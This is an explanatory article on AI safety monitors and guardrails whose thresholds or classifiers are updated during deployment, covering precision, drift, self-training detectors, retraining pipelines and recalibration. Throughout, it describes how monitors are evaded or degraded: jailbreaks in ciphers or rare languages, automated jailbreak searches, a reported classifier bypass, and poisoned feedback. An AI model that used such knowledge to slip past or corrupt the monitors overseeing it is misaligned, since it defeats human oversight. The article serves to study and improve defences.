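# Risks of safety monitors that adjust their own thresholds during deployment

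## What a safety monitor is and how its threshold can change after release

A safety monitor is a program that reads an input, an output or an event, scores how likely it is to be harmful, and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. Spam filters, network intrusion detectors and the classifiers that platforms run over users' posts all work this way. Chatbot developers now use monitors with language models too. A monitor that screens the inputs or outputs of a language model, or of an AI agent built on one, is usually called a guardrail.

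A monitor's threshold, T, is the score at or above which the alarm goes off. In many monitors, T stays the same after release. Others change during deployment because software resets T from live traffic, engineers retrain the scorer on new cases, or users' reports feed back into it. These updates let a monitor keep up with attacks that did not exist when its makers tested it. However, the updated monitor may differ from the one that passed the tests, and anyone who can influence the updates can influence what the monitor lets through.

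### Scores and alarms

SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, is a simple example of this design. It adds up the points for every rule that applies to an email and marks the email as spam if the total reaches T, which is 5.0 by default. *Adjusting Rule Scores*, a page on the project's wiki, describes this default as "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user, but less so for an internet provider with thousands of customers.

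A moderation classifier uses a trained model instead of hand-written rules. OpenAI's classifier for developers returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence. Developers can act on the flag or write their own policy based on the scores.

When a chatbot's safety monitor raises an alarm, the system can send the request to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers around the company's model Claude Fable 5 that catch risky biology requests and hand them to a model with weaker biological abilities. A threshold can also determine which exchanges get a second check. In the guardrail from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a light first classifier passes every exchange above its threshold to a larger second one. About 5.5% of traffic reaches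 the second stage, and the whole system refuses 0.05% of production queries.

Whether a high score means danger or safety is a matter of convention. It more commonly means danger, so raising the threshold T produces fewer alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) scores safety instead, so the alarm sounds when the score falls below the threshold, and raising T produces more alarms.

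### What an alarm is worth

Two rates describe how a monitor performs at a given T. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the rest are misses. To measure these rates, someone must first sort cases into harmless and harmful by hand. The developers of SpamAssassin did this with about 57,000 emails. SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages* reports that at T = 5.0 the filter marked 9 of 29,452 legitimate emails as spam (0.03%) and caught 27,220 of 27,908 spam emails (97.5%). These two rates are the filter's operating point.

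A monitor's operating point depends on the traffic it receives and may not hold when that traffic changes. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its safety training. They set thresholds to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model behind it.

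Neither rate tells the person who answers the alarms what they most want to know, which is how often an alarm is right. That share is the monitor's precision, and it depends on how rare harm is. Take a service with 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate and an 80% detection rate. The monitor flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless requests, which makes 999 false alarms, and 80 of the harmful ones. Of 1,079 alarms, 80 are right: about 7%. In general, with π for the harmful share of traffic, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate,

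$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

When one request in a thousand is harmful, the false-positive rate f has 999 times the weight of the detection rate d in the denominator of the precision formula. In the example, perfect detection would raise precision only to 9%, while dividing f by ten would raise it to 44%.

The classic statement of the problem comes from network security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be right. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations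 and paper mills suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before its precision falls that low, and he expected security staff to learn to ignore a detector with low precision.

For the same reason, the unflagged traffic looks clean. In the example, the monitor misses 20 harmful requests among the 98,921 it does not flag, so a reviewer sampling unflagged requests at random would read nearly 5,000, on average, to find each miss.

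Raising T lowers both rates, or at best leaves them where they were. How much each one falls depends on how the scores spread out. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of harmless and harmful requests each form a bell curve of the same width. Moving T by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of that width, then has these effects on the example:

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Harmful requests caught | Misses | Precision |
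|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation lower | 3.4% | 91% | about 3,390 | 91 | 9 | 2.6% |
| As in the example | 1% | 80% | 999 | 80 | 20 | 7.4% |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 0.24% | 63% | about 235 | 63 | 37 | 21% |

Precision usually rises with T, but not always. If the highest-scoring traffic is harmless, such as questions from toxicology students studying for an exam, raising T removes a larger share of the true alarms than of the false ones.

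Real monitors show the same trade-off. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reset the threshold on a language model that screened emails, without changing the model. The false-positive rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, and the detection rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With the traffic in the worked example, those changes would mean about 3,200 fewer false alarms and six more misses a day. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a miss does, which the score doesn't measure.

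### The update loop

In a monitor that adapts, the verdicts feed back into the monitor:

traffic → score → verdict → feedback → update → new verdicts on new traffic

Feedback here means any signal that an update uses, including reviewers' labels, user reports, appeals and the monitor's own verdicts. Suppose the service in the example updates its monitor every night. On Monday, 1,079 requests raise an alarm, and reviewers mark 80 as harmful and 999 as harmless. That night, software uses those labels to adjust the threshold T or retrain the scorer, and the changed monitor checks Tuesday's requests.

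This is a loop because Monday's verdicts determined which requests the reviewers labeled. They never read the other 98,921, so the data for the update didn't include the 20 misses. If T had been higher on Monday, they would have read fewer requests, and Tuesday's monitor would have been different. An adapting monitor therefore helps determine which data it learns from, whereas an ordinary classifier learns from a dataset that someone assembled beforehand.

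A filter can also learn without human reviewers. SpamAssassin has an auto-learning mode in which the filter trains on mail it has scored itself, a practice known as self-training. According to its documentation, by default the filter learns from messages that score below 0.1 as legitimate mail and from those that score above 12.0 as spam. It doesn't learn from messages between those scores, which include all the doubtful mail on either side of the 5.0 threshold. As precautions, the developers made the auto-learning decision ignore certain tests and required a message to score at least three points from its header and three from its body before the filter can learn from it as spam. These precautions make the filter less likely to learn from mislabeled mail, but its training mail is still selected by its own scores.

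*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that modify themselves, treats guardrail updates the same way. An update that improves detection now also affects the evidence used for later updates, and the improvement doesn't prove that the examples used to train it were sound.

### Degrees of adaptation

Monitors differ in how much of this loop runs after release, and in who or what runs it. A frozen monitor keeps its original scorer and threshold. For other monitors, an administrator periodically reviews recent alarms and complaints and picks a new T, or software adjusts T automatically, for instance to keep each day's alarms within the number that reviewers can handle. Retraining changes the scorer itself, using newly labelled cases. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese security company Sangfor has updated its production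 guardrail mainly this way since April 2026. Some guardrails leave the trained model unchanged but add rules or a memory drawn from past incidents.

This last design is the least familiar. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents whose users occasionally report a wrong decision. Between periods of use, a language model turns the reports into short written rules, such as one allowing professionals in confidential roles to share public information. When a new case resembles an old one, the guardrail's prompt includes the relevant rules. If no rule applies, the original guardrail decides alone. Neither the base model's weights nor any threshold T on its scores changes, but the same request can get a different verdict a week later.

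### Moving the threshold and retraining the scorer

Moving T and retraining the scorer are different operations, and the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues makes the difference exact. A detector gives request x the score s(x; R), where R is the reference data behind the scorer, such as its training examples. The threshold comes from a separate set C of harmless requests and a target false-positive rate α:

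$$\tau = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{\,s(c;R) : c \in C\,\}\big)$$

The formula sets the threshold so that only a share α of the scores in C lies above it. Replacing C moves the threshold without changing any scores, while replacing R changes both the scores and the threshold calculated from them.

With the scorer fixed, the order of requests from least to most suspicious is fixed too, and T is a cutoff in that order. Lowering T makes the monitor flag everything it flagged before and some more. Retraining the scorer changes the order, which can catch more harm at the same false-positive rate. No choice of T can do that. In one experiment by Schirmer and colleagues on spotting faulty mathematical reasoning, a purpose-trained scorer caught over 90% of the faulty solutions at a false-positive rate near 30%, while a signal that needed less compute caught around half. Changing the order can also weaken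 detection of some attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed the reference data to improve detection of one family of jailbreaks, detection of others could fall.

When a question suddenly starts or stops getting through, the user cannot tell whether T moved or the scorer changed. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define forbidden content for its biology guardrail and retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's tests, biology requests then went to the other model about 85% less often. Anthropic illustrates this change with a boundary that slides along a scale from benign to harmful, much as a threshold would. Retraining the same product's cybersecurity classifier in June had the opposite effect. The new version blocked a reported bypass in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it also flagged more harmless coding requests.

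A value of T is also meaningful only for a particular scorer. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), a paper on small models that decide when to offer a user a hint, compared six candidates and found that the threshold for a 2% false-alarm rate varied by a factor of more than three. One model lost 28 points of F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision with detection rate, when run at another's threshold. The same problem can arise when a company updates a scorer that other developers use. OpenAI plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously and tells developers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. If a developer leaves a rule such as "block above 0.8" unchanged, an upgrade can still change what the monitor blocks.

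### Four ways to fail

Drift is a failure that affects frozen monitors too. It is change over time in harmless traffic, in attacks or in the model that the monitor reads, and it moves the operating point even if nobody changes T. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a guardrail and its threshold fixed while replacing the underlying language model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the guardrail ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before. With the worked example's traffic, that would be about 15,100 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

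Updating a monitor can correct for drift, but it introduces three other risks. The first is poisoned feedback, which is data or reports that someone deliberately supplies so that an update makes the monitor worse. Axelsson listed as a weakness of self-learning intrusion detectors that an attacker might teach them to accept his activity as normal. The second is desensitization, a gradual decline over many updates in what the monitor catches, which can happen without an attacker. The third is that audits can become outdated, because a test describes only the version tested, and a different one may be in use by the time the findings are published.

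## Retraining a detector as threats change, and what it forgets

One reason to update a monitor is that a frozen one quickly falls behind new attacks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and ran it unchanged on the other nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, because the jailbreaks in circulation had changed and its training data contained only the old ones.

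### Retraining on the detector's own labels

People could label every new prompt and retrain the detector each week, but on a busy service that would cost far too much. Piet and colleagues instead tried self-training, with no human labeling after the first month. Their detector was a small language model fine-tuned to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Each week, the current version labeled the new prompts. The researchers added these to all the earlier data and trained a new version on the full set to use the following week.

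At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, weekly self-training cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining every week on correct human labels also gave a miss rate of 0.3%, so months of labeling work would not have reduced misses any further in this test.

A detector can improve by training on its own verdicts, probably because a new jailbreak shares much of its wording with older ones. The current version recognizes the shared wording, and retraining then ties the new wording to the jailbreak label as well. The detector can then catch a later jailbreak that keeps only the new wording. This works only if jailbreaks change gradually. If a jailbreak has nothing in common with its predecessors, the detector labels it "harmless", and the next version trains on that mistake.

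The way Piet and colleagues built their dataset helped keep the steps small. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 texts on JailbreakChat, a website where users posted reusable jailbreaks and voted on them. To imitate real use, the researchers drew ten a day, favoring texts that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and attached a different harmful request to each. The detector therefore received the same texts repeatedly, and fewer than two new ones appeared in an average week.

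Even on this gentle material, self-training failed when the detector started from too little human-labeled data. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Human-labeled data at the start | Retraining | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
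| One week | Monthly | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |

When started on one week of data, the self-trained detector did half a point worse than the frozen detector, which was never retrained (second row). That gap may be chance, because Piet and colleagues ran the one-week experiments only once, and the frozen detector's 98.0% has a margin of error of two points. The gap between self-labels and human labels is less likely to be chance. Retraining frequency mattered less than the starting data. With a full month of human labels at the start, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining on the last month's prompts.

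To save computing time, the researchers also tried retraining only on the half of the prompts the detector was least certain about. Detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the frozen detector's rate. Drift shows first in uncertain prompts, but the detector's own labels for those prompts are also the most likely to be wrong.

Jailbreaks are also much more common in the benchmark than in the service imagined earlier. They make up about one in six benchmark prompts, while only 100 of the service's 100,000 requests are harmful. At its final error rates, the detector would correctly label nearly 3,900 jailbreaks in the benchmark and wrongly label about 20 harmless prompts as jailbreaks. In the service, the same error rates would give about 100 right labels and 100 wrong ones, so about half of the prompts labeled as jailbreaks in the next training set would be harmless. Self-training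 can reinforce such errors.

### Attackers who respond to the detector

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers don't know about the detector, or at least don't write jailbreaks to get around it. This is a fair assumption about someone who copies a popular prompt from a website, but not about a determined attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* treats it as normal for adversaries to develop new attacks once a defense works, and Anthropic reports that jailbreaks have evolved to exploit previously unidentified weaknesses.

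Piet and colleagues tested the effect of an abrupt change with two attacks that were absent from their data, GCG and AutoDAN. Both use a program to search for text that makes a model comply. Of the prompts that drew a harmful answer, the self-trained detector caught 14% for GCG and 10% for AutoDAN. If it had then been retrained on its own labels, the prompts it missed would have been labeled harmless in the training data.

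The researchers therefore built a separate check, which they call active monitoring, that tests what a prompt does instead of how it reads. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request attached to it. It then combines the jailbreak with each of ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system counts the text as a jailbreak. This caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. On the main benchmark it was less accurate than the self-trained detector, and it works only after a model has answered, so it can't stop the first use of a jailbreak. It is useful for retraining because its labels don't depend on the detector's outputs. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could use it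 to find new kinds of jailbreak and add them to the training data.

### Stretching a few examples into a training set

When a new jailbreak is found, there may be only one example to train on. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender could gain from one example. For each of six jailbreaking strategies, the defender saw a single successful case. A language model summarized the trick in that case and applied it to other harmful requests, in 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers fine-tuned an existing guardrail on the results, mixed with harmless queries, and reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same, since a threshold can fail once the model behind it changes.

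Afterwards, attacks of the kinds the defender had seen succeeded less than 1/240 as often. Altered versions succeeded less than 1/15 as often. For example, the defender might have seen a request in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and then faced one in Morse code. Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. Across both groups, 12% of attacks succeeded when the researchers trained the guardrail on copies of the one observed case, and about 1.3% when they used all the variants. Refusals of harmless queries hardly rose, although Peng and colleagues point out that they took the harmless queries for training and testing from the same collection, which probably helped.

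The method always lets the first attack through, so Peng and colleagues consider it suitable where each successful attack does little damage and the developer can notice the jailbreak and retrain before the damage adds up. They think it may be inadequate on its own where one answer could cause a disaster. They also warn that attackers who learn how the method works may design attacks around it.

### How Sangfor retrains its guardrail

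Sangfor has built a similar process into a commercial product. Its guardrail, described by Ming and colleagues, is a 1.7-billion-parameter model that labels a request or a single exchange as harmful or harmless. Each round of retraining deals with one new threat, either a way to disguise familiar requests, such as rewriting them in classical Chinese, or a subject missing from the training data, such as help with gambling. Before the gambling round, the guardrail caught 43% of the harmful cases on a gambling test and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones.

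A retraining round starts only when Sangfor's security team confirms the threat. The team then writes a description that distinguishes harmful cases from harmless ones and attaches at least 30 examples. Ming and colleagues keep this human step to make the process hard to poison.

Language models then write about 4,000 new training examples, half of them harmful. In the gambling round, a harmful example asks which betting system is more scientific for a dice game, and a harmless one asks how banks can detect illegal flows of money. The harmless examples stay close to the subject because the guardrail could otherwise score well by flagging every mention of gambling. For disguises such as classical Chinese, the system rewrites harmless requests in the same style so that the guardrail doesn't flag requests for their style alone.

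Next, software checks the format of each example and tests its label against the team's description. The current guardrail then classifies every example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The software keeps all the hard examples and adds some easy ones. It adds up to half as many easy examples as hard ones for the label the guardrail already handles better, and up to a quarter as many for the other label. In the gambling round, 2,740 examples remained.

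In one experiment, a guardrail retrained without the easy examples flagged 8.8% of harmless cases in the gambling test, compared with 1.5% when retrained on the usual mix. Its detection rate also fell, from 99% to 90%.

Each round of training starts from the original base model and uses the examples kept from every round so far. Engineers can therefore discard a bad version without carrying any of its training into the next one. A formula in the paper's overview starts from the deployed guardrail instead, but the detailed method and the training settings both start from the base model.

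The new version must then pass an update gate, which is a test that a change has to pass before it takes effect. The gate uses F1, which combines precision with detection rate. If F<sub>new</sub> is the score on the new threat and Δ is the largest drop on any earlier threat, compared with the guardrail in use, the rule is:

$$
\text{next step} =
\begin{cases}
\text{generate new data} & \text{if } F_{\text{new}} < 90\\
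\text{deploy} & \text{if } F_{\text{new}} \ge 95 \text{ and } \Delta \le 5\\
\text{repair} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose a new version scores 97 on gambling but drops from 96 to 90 on classical Chinese. The six-point drop blocks that version, and the system repairs it with reinforcement learning, which trains it by rewarding correct verdicts and, here, penalizing misses more heavily than false alarms. Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues studied in detail needed this repair. A threat that fails twice goes to a person. The rule compares each version only with the previous one, so small drops could add up.

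From April to June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and this process closed 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data. In the six rounds reported in detail, retraining took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The security team's older manual method took 40 to 90 hours.

The largest improvement was on false claims about which country a territory belongs to, where the F1 score rose from 21.56 to 98.98. One test case is a question about hot pot that wrongly places the Chinese city of Chongqing in South Korea. Sangfor's harm categories follow the content rules of the country where it operates, and the first on its list is subversion of state power. The process lets a guardrail quickly enforce whatever its operator confirms as harmful, and a high score doesn't show that the operator's judgments about harm were sound.

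Harmful cases are also far more common in the test sets than in ordinary traffic. They make up nearly half of the gambling test, so precision, and therefore F1, would probably be lower in ordinary use. Ming and colleagues also tested the final version on three sets of attacks from other researchers' work, and it scored between 92 and 97. This suggests that the guardrail had learned more than patterns specific to Sangfor's customers. However, those three sets contain no harmless cases, so they can't measure false alarms.

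### Catastrophic forgetting and replay

Sangfor retrains from the base model and includes old examples to avoid catastrophic forgetting, a well-known weakness of neural networks in which training on new examples makes them worse at what they learned before. A network uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for everything it does. Each training step changes them to reduce the error on the examples in that step. If a detector trains only on jailbreaks in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, it can get better at recognizing those while getting worse at judging role-playing jailbreaks or ordinary questions.

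The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Training then looks for weights θ that keep the total of two errors low:

$$
L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{old}}(\theta)
$$

Here L<sub>new</sub> is the error on the new examples, L<sub>old</sub> is the error on the stored ones, and λ sets how much the old ones count. Setting λ to zero gives the detector no protection against forgetting old cases, while a very large λ would let it learn little from the new ones.

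Piet and colleagues trained every new version on all the earlier data, which is the fullest form of replay. They note that the training set grows every week, which could become too expensive over several years. Sangfor slows the growth by discarding many of the easy examples. Each round adds 2,000 to 2,800 examples, about 1% of the roughly 200,000 used to train the first version of its guardrail.

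At Sangfor, replay worked well but didn't prevent every loss. Ming and colleagues tracked the guardrail's scores on six older, general benchmarks. In the gambling round, its score on a moderation benchmark from OpenAI fell by four points, to 73.8. Two rounds later it was 76.8, just below its initial 77.0. The other five scores ended higher than they began. When the researchers repeated all six rounds with three other base models, the largest overall drop on any general benchmark was 1.7 points. These losses are small for six new abilities. However, the deployment rule covers only the threats from earlier rounds, so it would not have blocked a much larger drop on the general benchmarks.

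*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a guardrail is updated without replay. The researchers built theirs on GPT-2, an early and very small language model, and updated it with one jailbreak at a time. After each update they retested it on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 harmful and 314 harmless. When the updates could change all the weights, the guardrail caught every test jailbreak, but its F1 score on the ordinary prompts ended at 80. They also tried freezing the original weights and training only a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA. With LoRA, the guardrail caught 99% of the jailbreaks on average and scored 85 on the ordinary prompts, about the same as before the updates.

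The difference of five points may understate the damage. A guardrail that flagged all 954 prompts would catch every harmful one, and 67% of its alarms would be correct, which gives an F1 score of 80.3. The version with no frozen weights scored 80.0 and caught 100% of the jailbreaks, so it may have been flagging almost everything. Its updates contained only jailbreaks, so nothing in them rewarded it for leaving a harmless prompt alone. If it was flagging almost everything, it had lost its ability to recognize harmless prompts, and a test that counted only misses would have shown a perfect result.

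Yang and colleagues also trained a single copy of the guardrail on ten kinds of jailbreak in sequence, and it caught 100% of the test prompts for each. They conclude that it retained what it had learned about earlier attacks. But they tested it on each kind only just after training on that kind, so the results don't show whether it still caught the first kind after learning the tenth.

### Threats that look like ordinary text

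Even a guardrail that forgets nothing can learn only from the cases that reach its updates. AdaptiveGuard selects those cases by how unusual they look. It turns each prompt x into a list of numbers f(x) and measures how far that lies from the typical harmless prompt and the typical harmful prompt in its training data, using the shorter of the two distances:

$$
d(x) = \min_{c}\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}
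$$

Here μ<sub>c</sub> is the average for class c (harmless or harmful), and Σ describes how widely the training prompts spread in each direction. A prompt x triggers an update if its d(x) is larger than that of 99% of the training prompts.

Yang and colleagues tested a system that updates its guardrail in response to attacks. They used ten kinds of jailbreak, including requests in Base64, in cipher and in Zulu, and the system recognized 95.5% of the jailbreak requests as unusual. Once an attack triggered updates, the guardrail typically needed only two to reach its best detection rate.

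AdaptiveGuard can fail to adapt when harmful content is written in ordinary sentences. Ming and colleagues ran it on Sangfor's six threats, and it never adapted to two of them: false claims about territory, where it scored 18.8, and dangerous safety advice, such as telling people to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas. These prompts were in plain language, and AdaptiveGuard did not mark them as unusual, so no update began. On the other four threats, it marked between 20% and 60% of the examples as unusual. Although AdaptiveGuard was a rival to their own system, Ming and colleagues helped it on those four threats by letting it train on all of Sangfor's examples, including the ones it had failed to mark.

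The selection rule can also pick out harmless prompts, because many of them are unusual. On the imagined service, a cutoff that 1% of ordinary training prompts exceed would select about 1,000 harmless requests a day and at most 100 harmful ones. The system might rate a question in Zulu about train times as just as unusual as a jailbreak in Zulu. The experiments by Yang and colleagues avoided this problem because they used only jailbreak prompts for updates.

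Sangfor also searches its traffic for unfamiliar material, but it compares prompts by meaning. For each conversation, software calculates the average distance to the ten most similar training examples. It groups the most distant conversations by subject and sends a group to the security team once it reaches 30 conversations. The team then decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise. This method can find a new subject even if the sentences look ordinary. But although Sangfor has automated most of the retraining, Ming and colleagues report that it learns what its guardrail misses mainly from customers.

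### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about their own updates

The largest AI companies also expect to keep changing their guardrails. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5 that its cybersecurity classifiers may change based on feedback and experience. The June 2026 retraining began after Amazon researchers reported a way around the classifier. Anthropic had a new version ready about two weeks later, after working with the US government, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards. Two weeks is much longer than Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours, but Sangfor's figure excludes release review. For the most serious jailbreaks, Anthropic proposes to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity.

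Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran regression tests, which repeat old tests after a change to find anything that has stopped working (*Safety overview*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), these tests check that its protections still cover all the jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. The company also has a team on call around the clock for new jailbreaks. Replay makes forgetting less likely, while regression tests can reveal it before release, but only for attacks that someone has already found and stored.

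Both methods assume that the old labels are still right. Piet and colleagues state explicitly that the correct label for a prompt never changes in their setup. Anthropic's biology update in August 2026 broke that assumption, because the company had decided to allow many requests that it used to block. Replaying the old examples unchanged would have taught the classifier the old policy, so Anthropic needed new data to match its rewritten rules, which experts inside and outside the company had commented on. It then checked that the retrained classifier would still generally catch harmful requests and research that could serve harmful ends, but the announcement doesn't say how many harmful requests it misses.

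## Rules that move a threshold automatically

Retraining takes most of a day even at Sangfor's speed, and it needs thousands of new examples. Moving the threshold T takes one calculation, so software can do it every night or after every request. The calculation needs input data, such as stored test cases, recent traffic or users' complaints, and the choice of data determines what the monitor keeps steady and what can change.

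| Rule | What it reads | What it holds constant | What it lets slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset on stored harmless cases | Current scores of harmless cases kept for this purpose | The false-positive rate on cases like those | Detection rate, number of alarms |
| Alarm budget | Scores of all recent traffic | The number of alarms | Detection rate, false-positive rate |
| Error-driven steps | Reports of false alarms, request by request | The long-run average of reported false alarms | Detection rate, and the false-positive rate in any particular week |
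| Risk control | Labeled cases collected before release | One chosen error rate, while traffic resembles those cases | That same error rate, once traffic changes |

A developer can also leave T alone, which looks like the cautious option.

### What happens to a frozen threshold

In experiments from November 2026, Shire and Kim tested in detail what happens when T is kept fixed. Their guardrails were probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, instead of the prompt's text. Probes take little compute to run, but they depend on a model that its developer may replace at any time.

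For each test, the researchers trained a probe on prompts from a pool of 4,000, half of them harmful. They set T so that the probe flagged 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the model with its successor and ran the same probe on the same prompts without changing T. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained five versions of each probe and redrew 1,000 times the split between harmless prompts used to set T and those used to test it.

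They did this for 16 public model updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons. All nine comparisons in the first phase started from a base model, and most replaced it with the version trained to follow instructions. The second phase mostly covered later releases and later training stages of models that already followed instructions.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine first-phase comparisons. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two of the nine and fell to about a twentieth of its old value in another. The phases also differed in how the researchers fed prompts to the models, so these counts don't show that one kind of update is safer than another.

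The rise from 1.01% to 15.12% came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, with its instruction-trained version. AUROC, the usual measure of ranking quality, only fell from 0.917 to 0.911. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The detection rate rose from 40% to 79%, so a team that counted only the attacks it caught would have thought the guardrail had improved. On 250 safe prompts designed to expose excessive caution, a probe at one of the model's middle layers flagged 5% before the update and 48% after it.

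The next Mistral update, from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of the instruction-trained model, had the opposite effect. The detection rate fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. This failure is harder to notice because the guardrail raises fewer flags. A check based on AUROC, with criteria from an earlier benchmark, found no problem in any of the 18 comparisons.

AUROC can't reveal these failures because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and T is 2.33, which flags 1% of them. An update then turns every score s into 1.2s + 0.5. The order stays the same, but the harmless scores now have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2. As a result, 6.4% of them are above T.

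Shire and Kim built a check on this idea. It takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the harmless scores before the update (0) and after it (1), and estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed:

$$
G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}
$$

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. In the example, G is 6.4. The check raises a flag when G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Across 156 combinations of update and model layer, it flagged 92% of those where the rate had doubled or halved, while the AUROC check flagged 2% of them. The G check cleared 90% of the rest.

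Training meant to make a model safer can cause its guardrail to flag too many harmless prompts. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model briefly on different datasets. After 25 training steps on general instructions, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target, compared with 21 times after 25 steps on a safety dataset. They think safety training moved harmless prompts toward the side that the probe classifies as harmful, but they present this as an interpretation and ran each kind of training only once.

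Freezing T can therefore change how strictly a guardrail treats harmless prompts. In 11 of the 18 comparisons, without any change by the operator, the guardrail became at least twice as strict or twice as lenient as the operator had chosen.

### Resetting the threshold on stored harmless cases

The simplest repair repeats the calculation that set T in the first place, using the new scores of the stored harmless cases C:

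$$
T = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{\,s_{\text{new}}(c) : c \in C\,\}\big)
$$

With 1,000 stored prompts and a target false-positive rate α of 1%, the rule sets the threshold T to about the tenth-highest score. This brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase comparisons. The adjustment required no new labels, only running 1,000 prompts through the model again.

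The reset doesn't always restore the old detection rate. After the first Mistral update, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught with its reset threshold fell from 40% to 35% on one dataset and from 71% to 63% on the other. In the remaining comparisons, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose. But the formula uses no data from harmful cases, so it would return a normal-looking T even if the new model had made the probe useless. An operator can find that out only by also testing the probe on harmful cases.

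Cisco's AI security division has turned this reset into a routine procedure for production. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a conversion that gives every score a fixed meaning. After conversion, 1% of harmless cases score 0.3 or higher, 0.1% score 0.5 or higher, and 0.01% score 0.7 or higher. Each release gets its own conversion, so a customer's rule to block everything above 0.5 keeps the same false-positive rate when the underlying model changes, which OpenAI does not promise for its moderation scores.

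Berlin calibrates only on harmless cases because they are plentiful and change slowly, while attacks are rare and change fast. The idea comes from radar, where engineers have long adjusted the detection threshold to the background noise to keep false alarms steady. In a test on credit-card transactions, a target false-positive rate of 0.1% gave a measured rate of 0.1005% on transactions that weren't used to set the conversion. Berlin measures detection separately and notes that a detector that caught almost nothing at low false-positive rates would still calibrate correctly.

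The reset needs more harmless cases than one might expect. To get within a relative error r of a target rate p about 95% of the time, Berlin's planning rule is

$$
n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}
$$

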